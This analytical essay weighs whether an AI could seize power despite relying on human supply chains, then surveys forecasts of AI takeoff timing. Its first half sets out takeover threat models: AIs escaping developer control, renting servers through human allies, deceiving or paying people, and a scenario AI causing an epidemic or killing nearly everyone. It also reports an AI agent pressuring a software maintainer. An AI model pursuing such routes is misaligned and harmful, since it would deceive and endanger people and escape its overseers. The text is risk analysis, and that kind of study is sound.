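Hardware is the easiest resource to use without owning it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, points out in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that customers can rent servers without ever meeting the owner. An AI could pose as a customer or ask a human ally to sign the contract. It could also stay on its developer's servers and make its work there look normal. The owner can switch a server off, so the AI would want copies in many places. Spreading copies is harder for a large model, because each copy may need many chips with very fast connections between them.

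Repairs become urgent more slowly. Chips can work for years, but fans, pumps, cables and transformers keep failing, and for now people replace them. An AI with money could pay technicians as any company does. Making new chips would take the whole supply chain from quartz to lithography, but an AI that only had to keep running for five years might never need new chips.

An AI needs a constant supply of energy. It can buy power from the grid, but the grid depends on people who go to work every day. Solar panels and batteries need much less attention and could support a small number of AIs.

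Every human ruler has relied on other people to supply and use force, though this looks like the hardest kind of help to secure because soldiers can refuse orders. A dictator can stay in power without owning a steelworks or knowing how to repair a tank, as long as enough people obey and the rest can't organise.

So an AI might take power without owning any of the four, but the people who control each one it uses would have a chance to refuse. The critique then depends on whether people would notice what was happening and refuse together before the AI could replace them.

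### Destroying the industry it lives on

In "Foom and Doom" (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicts a sudden jump to superintelligence on very little hardware. A reader accepted this for the sake of argument, but objected that even a superintelligence would need logistics. This objection is most convincing against an AI that attacks too early.

The reader argued that nearly every robot, chip and power station depends on trade between people, and that an AI that disabled human society would stop that trade. Power grids would collapse within days, and the AI would run out of electricity within two weeks. Its robots would soon wear out, with no working factories to replace them. Rebuilding might take at least 300 to 3,000 years, because the AI would have little computing power and people have already used up the most accessible resources. On this view, the hard part of a takeover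 is automating enough of the economy to do without people, which takes time and means people might catch the AI while it is trying.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone dies at once and leaves behind a single AI, as clever as John von Neumann, that runs on one chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips can last for decades if kept cool and clean. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, they can run another copy of the AI. The robots can also repair each other, build more robots from scrap, and eventually break into data centres that hold millions of chips.

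A data-centre chip that uses a kilowatt, including its cooling, would need about 14 solar panels rather than one, as well as batteries. A 400-watt panel produces perhaps 70 watts on average, because of nights and clouds. If each human equivalent took 10 kilowatts, as Cannell assumed, each would need more than 140 panels. Two robots could probably still collect that many from nearby roofs.

The reader hadn't realised that Byrnes's AI didn't need the grid. Once they understood this, they agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

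Making new chips would be the slowest part. In the interview with Collier, the journalist Timothy B. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who each look after a particular machine. Cotra, who was debating him, replied that companies will probably have trained AIs to do those jobs by then, because doing so is profitable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

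Byrnes thinks an AI could also use a simpler process to make chips. Electron beams can draw finer patterns than ASML's machines, and the equipment is much easier to build, but it is too slow for chipmakers to use in mass production. If one electron-beam machine took a week to pattern a single layer of a wafer, matching one lithography machine that exposes 150 wafers an hour would require about 25,000 of them. No company would pay for that many, but an AI with no competitors might still use them.

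An AI might therefore outlast the industry it destroyed. But it would lose nearly all its computing power, perhaps for decades. Byrnes's example also works only if a very capable AI can run on a few chips. An AI that understood this and cared about its own future would have good reason to wait.

### Outnumbering people

Karnofsky argues that AIs could take power through sheer numbers, without nanotechnology or even superhuman intelligence. His example assumes that the first AI able to do any remote job takes 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 per second to run. The computing used to train it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each. Those copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, before they had earned any money to rent more servers.

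The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing the training takes. The largest known training runs up to 2025 used less than a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. If a thousandth were enough, the same calculation would give only 300,000 copies, about the workforce of a very large company. An AI that arrives earlier than he assumed might therefore start with far fewer copies.

In Karnofsky's main scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while people install them throughout the economy. They then need a base where nobody can switch them off. They might get a human ally to rent one by offering money, promising good treatment later, or making a threat. From there, the AIs would earn money, recruit more people and build or take over weapons, until governments were as reluctant to attack them as to attack many small countries.

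Restricting AI to a few computers might not prevent a takeover, because an AI that escaped could copy itself onto other computers with little competition. Karnofsky gives no timetable and simply assumes that AIs around the world would cooperate against people.

Lee couldn't see how the AIs would get their weapons, even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. In most rich countries, a large factory needs permits, and officials would want to meet the person in charge. The workers would realise what they were building, and some would report it. A remote island would need a port and an airport first, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make guns, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

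A simple calculation supports him. If everyone who learns of a plan has a 1% chance of reporting it, the plan has a 37% chance of staying secret when 100 people know about it, and almost none when 1,000 do. But most of the people involved wouldn't have to know the plan, so they would have nothing to report. For example, someone could rent servers to what looks like an investment firm.

Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He wants people to keep AI away from weapons and essential infrastructure. Karnofsky expects people to give AI access to both because it would be profitable. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much control people will hand over to AI.

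In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025), Lee argues that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb and the mathematicians who broke German codes were cleverer than the politicians they worked for, but the politicians stayed in charge because they controlled the resources.

Byrnes's counterexample was Stalin, who gained control of the Soviet Union without superhuman intelligence. The reader answered that Stalin already held a powerful post in the Communist Party, was willing to wait, and didn't have to create a civilisation from nothing. Stalin became the party's General Secretary in 1922 and needed most of the decade to defeat his rivals. His career shows that a person can take over a huge country without owning its industry, but it is a much better example of a gradual takeover from a position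 of trust than of a sudden one from outside.

Lee also points out that people could ask other AIs for help. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly cleverer than the cleverest people, with rival companies a few months behind. That AI would have to outwit people advised by the second-best one. This is a good argument if a single AI goes rogue, but it fails if the other AIs side with the rogue, as Karnofsky assumes they would.

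### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquest of Mexico to dispute the idea that a would-be conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined. According to AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops, 16 cannons and 13 boats when he began his final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521. He also had between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army at most. The Spanish later betrayed these allies, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs.

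Cortés relied on local people instead of bringing his own supply chain. They fed his army, and thousands of porters carried the parts of his boats over the mountains to the lake around Tenochtitlan. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro had only a few hundred men when he captured the Inca emperor and began to give orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean.

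Some historians think stories like these give the Europeans too much credit. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall emphasises native allies and disease. The Aztec and Inca empires were both fairly new, and many of their subjects hated them. Restall also argues that the conquest remained incomplete for a long time. The Spanish captured the Inca emperor in 1532 but didn't take the last Inca stronghold until 1572. J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans in Asia had no great military advantage and usually had to defer to powerful local rulers.

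Kokotajlo replied that disease can't explain Afonso's success, because it didn't help the Portuguese in Asia. That's fair, but Afonso only controlled a chain of ports, which is much less than a continent.

The objections weaken the conquest as an example of what clever outsiders can do alone, but they strengthen the case against the supply-chain critique. If local allies did nearly all the work, a newcomer can take power through people who think they are using the newcomer for their own ends. An AI might find such allies among rival states, companies or political parties, though it would depend on them more than Cortés did on his. If his allies had deserted him, his men could still have eaten local food and sailed to Cuba, whereas an AI would stop running as soon as its allies cut off its electricity.

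The conquest was also fairly slow. Cortés needed more than two years to take the Aztec capital, and the Spanish needed decades to control the wider region. The Spanish kept people working in fields and silver mines because they couldn't replace those workers.

### A week or a few years

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence could replace people much sooner. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they guess that it would take less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. They describe trees as factories that copy themselves and turn air into wood, and conclude that an AI that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build such factories for its own purposes. If so, the AI would need human workers only until its first organisms could grow.

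Lee sees a tension between the book's claim that an AI could quickly design living things and its argument that some outcomes can't be predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't predict how an AI will turn out, because engineers grow it through training and don't design its thoughts. They say that evolution, likewise, might not produce a peacock's tail if it ran again, and that nobody, however clever, could predict the details. Lee expects an AI to need slow experiments to design living things, as people do.

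Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that engineers grew useful AI without understanding it, so an AI might grow useful organisms the same way. But that would take many rounds of trial and error, and in each round the AI would have to wait for the organisms to grow. So Lee's objection is strong against a timetable of a week but much weaker against one of several years.

In the fictional story in the middle of the book, an AI called Sable takes power more gradually. It escapes its developer's control and works through people it pays or deceives. It secretly causes an epidemic that makes people dependent on AI for treatment and creates a labor shortage, and companies use robots to replace the missing workers. Sable needs people to keep society running in the meantime, and they do so because they don't know it caused the epidemic.

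Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe an even more cooperative public in the scenario "AI 2027", which has two endings. In the worse one, an American company finds signs that its best AI is working against it, but keeps using it because a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to the company. The successor impresses politicians and generals, and the government gives it special economic zones where it can build factories and robots. China does much the same with its own AI. The two AIs then arrange a false peace between the countries. Once robots can do everything people did for the AIs, the AIs kill nearly everyone.

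This story fully accepts the dependence argument. The AI never attacks the existing supply chain and instead waits until people have built it a new one. They build it in public, and only the AI's intentions are secret. This avoids the problem Lee raises about permits and suspicious workers, because the government issues the permits.

The process takes a few years, during which the AI has to avoid exposure and governments have to keep believing that stopping would be more dangerous than continuing. It also depends on robots soon becoming much better than the ones that failed at household tasks in 2026, and on industry growing about as fast as the most optimistic estimates allow.

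### Evidence of influence in 2026

In each of these stories, an AI influences people, and there is now some evidence of how well AI can do this. In June 2026, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported that AI systems had been more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In August, the institute described an AI agent that had pressured a software maintainer, who refused to comply.

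The donation result is the more impressive of the two because people gave up something of their own. But a donation is a single, legal act that costs little and needs nobody else's agreement. An AI that wanted to control a chip factory would have to influence thousands of people for years, while their employers, the police and other AIs gave them reasons to refuse. The maintainer's case shows that an agent may try to pressure somebody without permission, and that one person can stop it by refusing.

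Neither case involved control of anything physical. The donation result does weaken one part of the critique, the idea that an AI without a body cannot affect the world, because anyone who can raise money from strangers can pay people to do physical work.

### When AI no longer needs people

The power version would stop being true once AI no longer needed human labour. Cotra writes that self-sufficient AIs might at first only make their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Eventually they would need more chips and power stations, and substitutes for whatever ran out. They would also have to survive pollution from their own factories and rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

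Robots would have to do more work than their repairs required. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours before it breaks. If repairing it and making the spare parts takes 5 hours of robot labour, 95 hours are left for growth. If it takes more than 100 hours, the robots can't maintain their numbers. Lee thinks this is where humanoids are weakest. He told Collier that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week wouldn't be economic, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. But he thinks cheap, reliable robots could do a great deal even with poor hands if somebody redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

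Cotra thinks AIs might control the world before they are self-sufficient, while people still do essential physical work. AIs that killed everyone at that point would die too. She therefore also wants to know how many people AI needs at each stage, and she guesses that the AIs of 2026 depend on tens of millions.

In the same interview, she suggested that millions of robots might one day need only thousands of people to help them. Lee thought the number would be far higher, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be there to do the rest. One per cent of the world's workers is about 35 million people, though an economy that existed only to support AI could need fewer because it could leave out many industries.

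The number of people matters because an AI can't secretly threaten or bribe ten million people, but it might manage a few hundred. These people might not need any skills, since an AI could watch through cameras on their heads and tell them what to do through earpieces. Lee thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace everyone at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

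Until AI becomes self-sufficient, people can refuse to mine, build, repair or deliver what it needs. But this only works if they know there is something to resist and enough of them act together. Refusing would also hurt them. Cutting off the electricity would stop hospitals and water pumps as well as data centres, and the harm would grow as more of the economy came to depend on AI.

People could keep their leverage for longer by continuing to do some jobs themselves. Even AIs that were able to run power stations might struggle to take over the work in time if people had been running them until everyone died. Cotra doubts people would keep doing these jobs for long. She expects AI companies, fabs and their suppliers to automate within a couple of years of being able to, because they like new technology and face little regulation. This is plausible for AI companies but less so for power companies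 and mines, which are heavily regulated, though she notes that AI companies could build up their own suppliers. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient.

### Harm without control

The critique is about lasting control, and it gives much less reassurance about harm. The 1918 influenza virus killed tens of millions of people without controlling anything. An AI could likewise do enormous damage by shutting down power grids or helping to start an epidemic, even if it then stopped working for lack of electricity.

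An AI that wanted to survive would avoid this if it understood its situation. But it might wrongly believe that a few robots were enough to keep it running, or it might pursue a goal that didn't require its own survival. It might also be following instructions from someone who wanted to cause harm. Its dependence on chip factories wouldn't protect anyone in any of these cases.

The same is true of lesser kinds of power. An AI could influence an election or blackmail an official without being able to govern a country. Lee accepts that AI may affect politics in unpredictable ways, but he considers this very different from causing human extinction.

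### A country that outgrows the others

A country that automated its industry first would have a much easier route to dominance than a rogue AI, because its government already has territory, taxes and an army. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his Forethought colleague, the philosopher William MacAskill, discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world.

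Suppose a country produces a quarter of world output and its economy begins to double every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. It would overtake all other countries combined in about 20 months and be ten times their size in just over five years. If its economy doubled every three years instead, it would need five and a half years to overtake them and about 17 to become ten times their size.

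Other countries would probably automate too. If two countries of equal size grow at the same rate but one starts earlier, the leader will be 2^(L/D) times as large as the other, where L is its head start and D is the doubling time.

| Doubling time | 6-month lead | 1-year lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
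| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |

A one-year lead would therefore matter little at the slower growth rates but a great deal at the fastest. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological advantage, which they think would be enough for military dominance. The 30-year figure fits ordinary growth of about 2.3% a year, at which an economy doubles in 30 years.

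But having twice a rival's output isn't the same as having technology 30 years ahead. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia, which has nuclear weapons. The United States was also far richer than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and they outlasted it. Robot soldiers might make occupations easier, and a large enough industry might eventually build defences against nuclear missiles, but a rival that saw this coming would have a reason to attack first.

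Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. Such a government can hold down consumption and override people who object to a new factory. At Binder's growth rates, an economy would grow about elevenfold in four years if it reinvested everything, but less than fourfold if people consumed part of the output. China also starts with an advantage in robots, since its factories installed more than half of the world's new ones in 2025.

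The supply-chain critique also applies to countries. No country makes advanced chips alone, so rivals could refuse to sell lithography machines, materials or spare parts to a country that seemed about to outgrow them. They would have to act early, because an embargo matters less once the country can make its own replacements. They would also have to agree on the embargo, even though each could make a lot of money by selling.

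## Forecasts and surveys on the timing of a takeoff

Countries that wanted to stop a rival from outgrowing them would need to know how long they had, but published dates for AI that matches or surpasses people range from 2027 to 2116. The range is wide partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several events that people may have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, including AI taking over AI research, AI affecting the physical world, and people losing the ability to change the outcome. Someone could expect automated research in 2027 and a transformed economy in 2040 without contradiction.

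### When AI might take over AI research

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027". In August 2026, the group forecast when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Its simplest method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that the milestone required an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then rise from 1 to 19 in about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, reaching the milestone around May 2028. The group also derived a doubling time of 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which would move the date to November 2027.

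METR then studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

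All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They will consider it to have arrived when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The AI Futures Project's simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and its full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because much of the evidence behind these methods comes from one company. The group's dates have also changed a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By the time of its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his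 own estimate for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also in dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. If most of the extra spending goes to chips, the acceleration can last only as long as Anthropic keeps getting more chips. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic made METR redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence.

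Naam objects more directly to the early dates. He calculates that in real work inside AI companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on standard benchmarks are more than 30 times as long. If OpenAI's figure doubled every four months, it would take about three years to reach tasks that take a person a month, and Naam thinks it is growing more slowly than the forecasts assume. These figures may understate progress, since researchers probably give AI harder work as it improves. But they are a good reason to doubt that benchmark results translate directly into automated research.

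*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious than the AI Futures Project. The 22 researchers who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They report some tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. They calculate that if AI then automates all AI research, progress could become ten times as fast as it is now within about 1.5 years.

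That calculation assumes that r, which measures how slowly ideas run out, stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and that nothing else slows progress. By the formula for r, progress becomes ten times as fast once software is about 130 times as efficient if r is 1.9, or a million times as efficient if r is 1.2. Nobody knows whether r would stay the same as efficiency rose that much. Chan and colleagues also point out that training runs can take three months or more, which could slow progress even if chips and hard-to-automate tasks didn't.

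Clark's own estimate is at least a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without people will exist by the end of 2028. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The two don't disagree, because Amodei was describing the start of a process that Clark expects to be complete by about 2028.

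### From better AI to new technology

Cotra goes further than any of these forecasts, arguing that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent new technologies radically faster than people could. She expects them to develop things like "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two into the process. Epoch AI, which quotes the claim, finds it quite plausible that automated research would quickly make AI far better than human experts, but sees less support for the idea that this would lead to such technologies.

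The claim is easier to believe if "develop" means producing a design rather than a working spacecraft. Accelerating a single tonne to 90% of the speed of light would take at least as much energy as the world uses in about two months. An AI might work out how to do it long before anyone could supply the energy.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that AI that can replace human researchers will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort should therefore grow much faster than before.

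They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less. If half of all fields advanced twenty times as fast and the other half didn't speed up, the average would still be about ten times the old pace. Their forecast could therefore come true without much acceleration in the fields that matter most for building factories.

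Many people between the two camps expect a fast capability takeoff followed by a slower impact takeoff. Davidson and Hadshar's account of the industrial explosion follows this sequence. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) similarly distinguishes an explosion inside the laboratories from its effects outside them. Chan and colleagues treat this sequence as a serious possibility, acknowledging that even AI that surpasses people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time.

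Suppose AI takes over AI research at the end of 2027 and AI progress becomes ten times as fast by the middle of 2029. If robots can do all industrial work by 2032, and Binder is right that the first doubling of energy production then takes about four years, the physical economy would double around 2036. AI would have changed drastically in about two years, while the physical economy would have taken nearly a decade to double.

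A slow second stage wouldn't necessarily be safer. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Physical delays would hold back the defence more than the attack.

The main reply to this middle position is that sufficiently capable AI would shorten the second stage too. It could design better robots, choose better experiments and automate chip factories. Two members of the AI Futures Project adjusted their August forecasts for this reason. Lifland shortened his estimate of the takeoff to allow for automated hardware production and a more automated economy. Brendan Halstead, his co-author, limited the time from fully automated coding to AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each run of his simulation used one of four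 equally likely limits: two years, five years, ten years or none.

Halstead thinks that automated hardware research would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely. But he chose his limits by judgement, not from a study of how quickly anyone could build a chip factory. His takeoff also ends with a cognitive milestone, so he counts factories only as a way to get better AI sooner. The reply gives a reason not to assume that today's delays will last, but it doesn't show how much shorter they would become.

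### What surveys ask

Surveys draw on far more people than these forecasts do, but their results depend heavily on the wording. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

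Both questions cover physical and cognitive work, and both concern what would be feasible rather than what companies would adopt. A machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view and responded to the wording. Opinion was also changing quickly, since a survey one year earlier had put the date for every task at 2060.

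AI Impacts also asked about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could cause an intelligence explosion, making technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Slightly more than half of the respondents gave the argument at least about an even chance of being right. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of its earlier surveys. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become about ten times as fast within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years. So most of them expected a great acceleration eventually, but few expected it immediately, even with machines that could do physical work.

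The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel, LEAP, about cognitive work only. It defines AGI as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, was 2047. The two expert medians together imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so the experts' unconditional median would be later.

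Some LEAP questions have experts predict other panellists' answers, which makes the results easy to misreport. According to *Introducing LEAP*, experts predicted, on average, that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The institute first presented this figure as a 23% probability of the scenario, and corrected it after criticism. Every expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose that scenario and still be almost certain that the majority would not.

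By July 2026, about 1,900 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted when the "first general AI system" would arrive, and their combined estimate was October 2032. The system must pass a two-hour conversation test and several other cognitive tests, and control a robot that assembles a model car. A Metaculus question about "weakly general AI", which has no robot task, had a combined estimate of August 2028. Its cognitive tests are also easier, so the robot task can't account for the whole four-year gap. In February 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse recorded a forecast of mid-2030 for the general system. The forecast therefore moved about two years later while AI improved quickly.

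In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict both the acceleration of AI research and its effects on society under several hypothetical conditions. This design is better because separate questions show whether people disagree about the acceleration or about what would follow from it. But eighteen people are too few to show what experts in general believe.

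### The forecasts compared

The table gives the starting and finishing events for the main forecasts. Where a forecast gives only a date, the starting point is the AI that existed when the forecast was made.

| Who | Starting event | Finishing event | Interval or date | Physical work or limits included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI of November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No |
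| Lifland and colleagues | AI of November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No |
| Clark | AI of May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | No |
| Amodei | Research led by people | Recursive self-improvement | Starting in September 2026 | No |
| Chan and colleagues | Fully automated AI research | AI progress ten times as fast | About 1.5 years, if r holds | No |
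| Cotra | Vast population of superhuman AIs | Nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft | A year or two | Physical result, but no estimate of delays |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI that can replace human researchers | A century of technological progress | Less than a decade | Partly, through slow experiments |
| LEAP experts | AI of spring 2026 | AGI in mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | No |
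| Metaculus | AI of July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | One robot task |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI of October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | Yes |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI of October 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 | Yes |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Technological progress ten times as fast | 20% within 2 years, 80% within 30 | Yes |

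Several of these forecasts could be right together because they concern different events. AI could take over AI research in 2027, and robots might still be unable to do every job in 2047. But some forecasters also disagree about AI itself, and counting factories won't settle that disagreement. Lifland and his colleagues give probabilities of 35–65% for AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028, while the LEAP experts' median date for something similar is more than twenty years later. Ege Erdil, the Mechanize co-founder, also expects AGI to take several decades, although he thinks it could then cause explosive growth.

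### How earlier forecasts have done

*AI 2027* (2025) is the easiest takeoff forecast to grade because it gives events month by month. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues meant the scenario to be fast, and explain in it that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI but their median dates were somewhat later. Scott Alexander suggested treating it as faster than about 80% of the possibilities (*Introducing AI 2027*, Astral Codex Ten).

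In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in its scenario, AI 2027. The scenario correctly predicted that automated coding would be the main development of early 2026. It also put Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones, and one measurement found a gap of about seven months. But it predicted that China's government would bring the country's AI projects together by the middle of the year, and the group saw no sign of this. The group was grading its own work, though it published its estimates for others to check.

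The overall score depends on which predictions count. The group had earlier put the pace at 65%, but Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that this figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the group's estimate, AI was speeding up research by only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Yet in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's findings that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution had changed very quickly, or nobody could measure it well, or both.

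Expert panels have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

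Forecasters surveyed about AI progress in 2025 did better. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Accuracy on benchmarks a year ahead is therefore little evidence of whose long-term forecast is right.

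None of these results tests whether AI can speed up the physical economy. Benchmarks mostly consist of work on a computer. "AI 2027" made a physical prediction about data centres, but people built those with existing suppliers. The scenario's robot factories come only after superintelligence, and in Alexander's summary people start to colonise space around 2030, so these predictions can't be checked yet.

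Experts who were too cautious about mathematics might not be too cautious about robots. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year, and it had none. One overconfident businessman is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but he erred in the opposite direction from the experts on mathematics. Forecasts like the robotics federation's for 2029 will provide a better test. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 and quickly makes robots useful, factories should install far more robots in 2029 than the federation expects.
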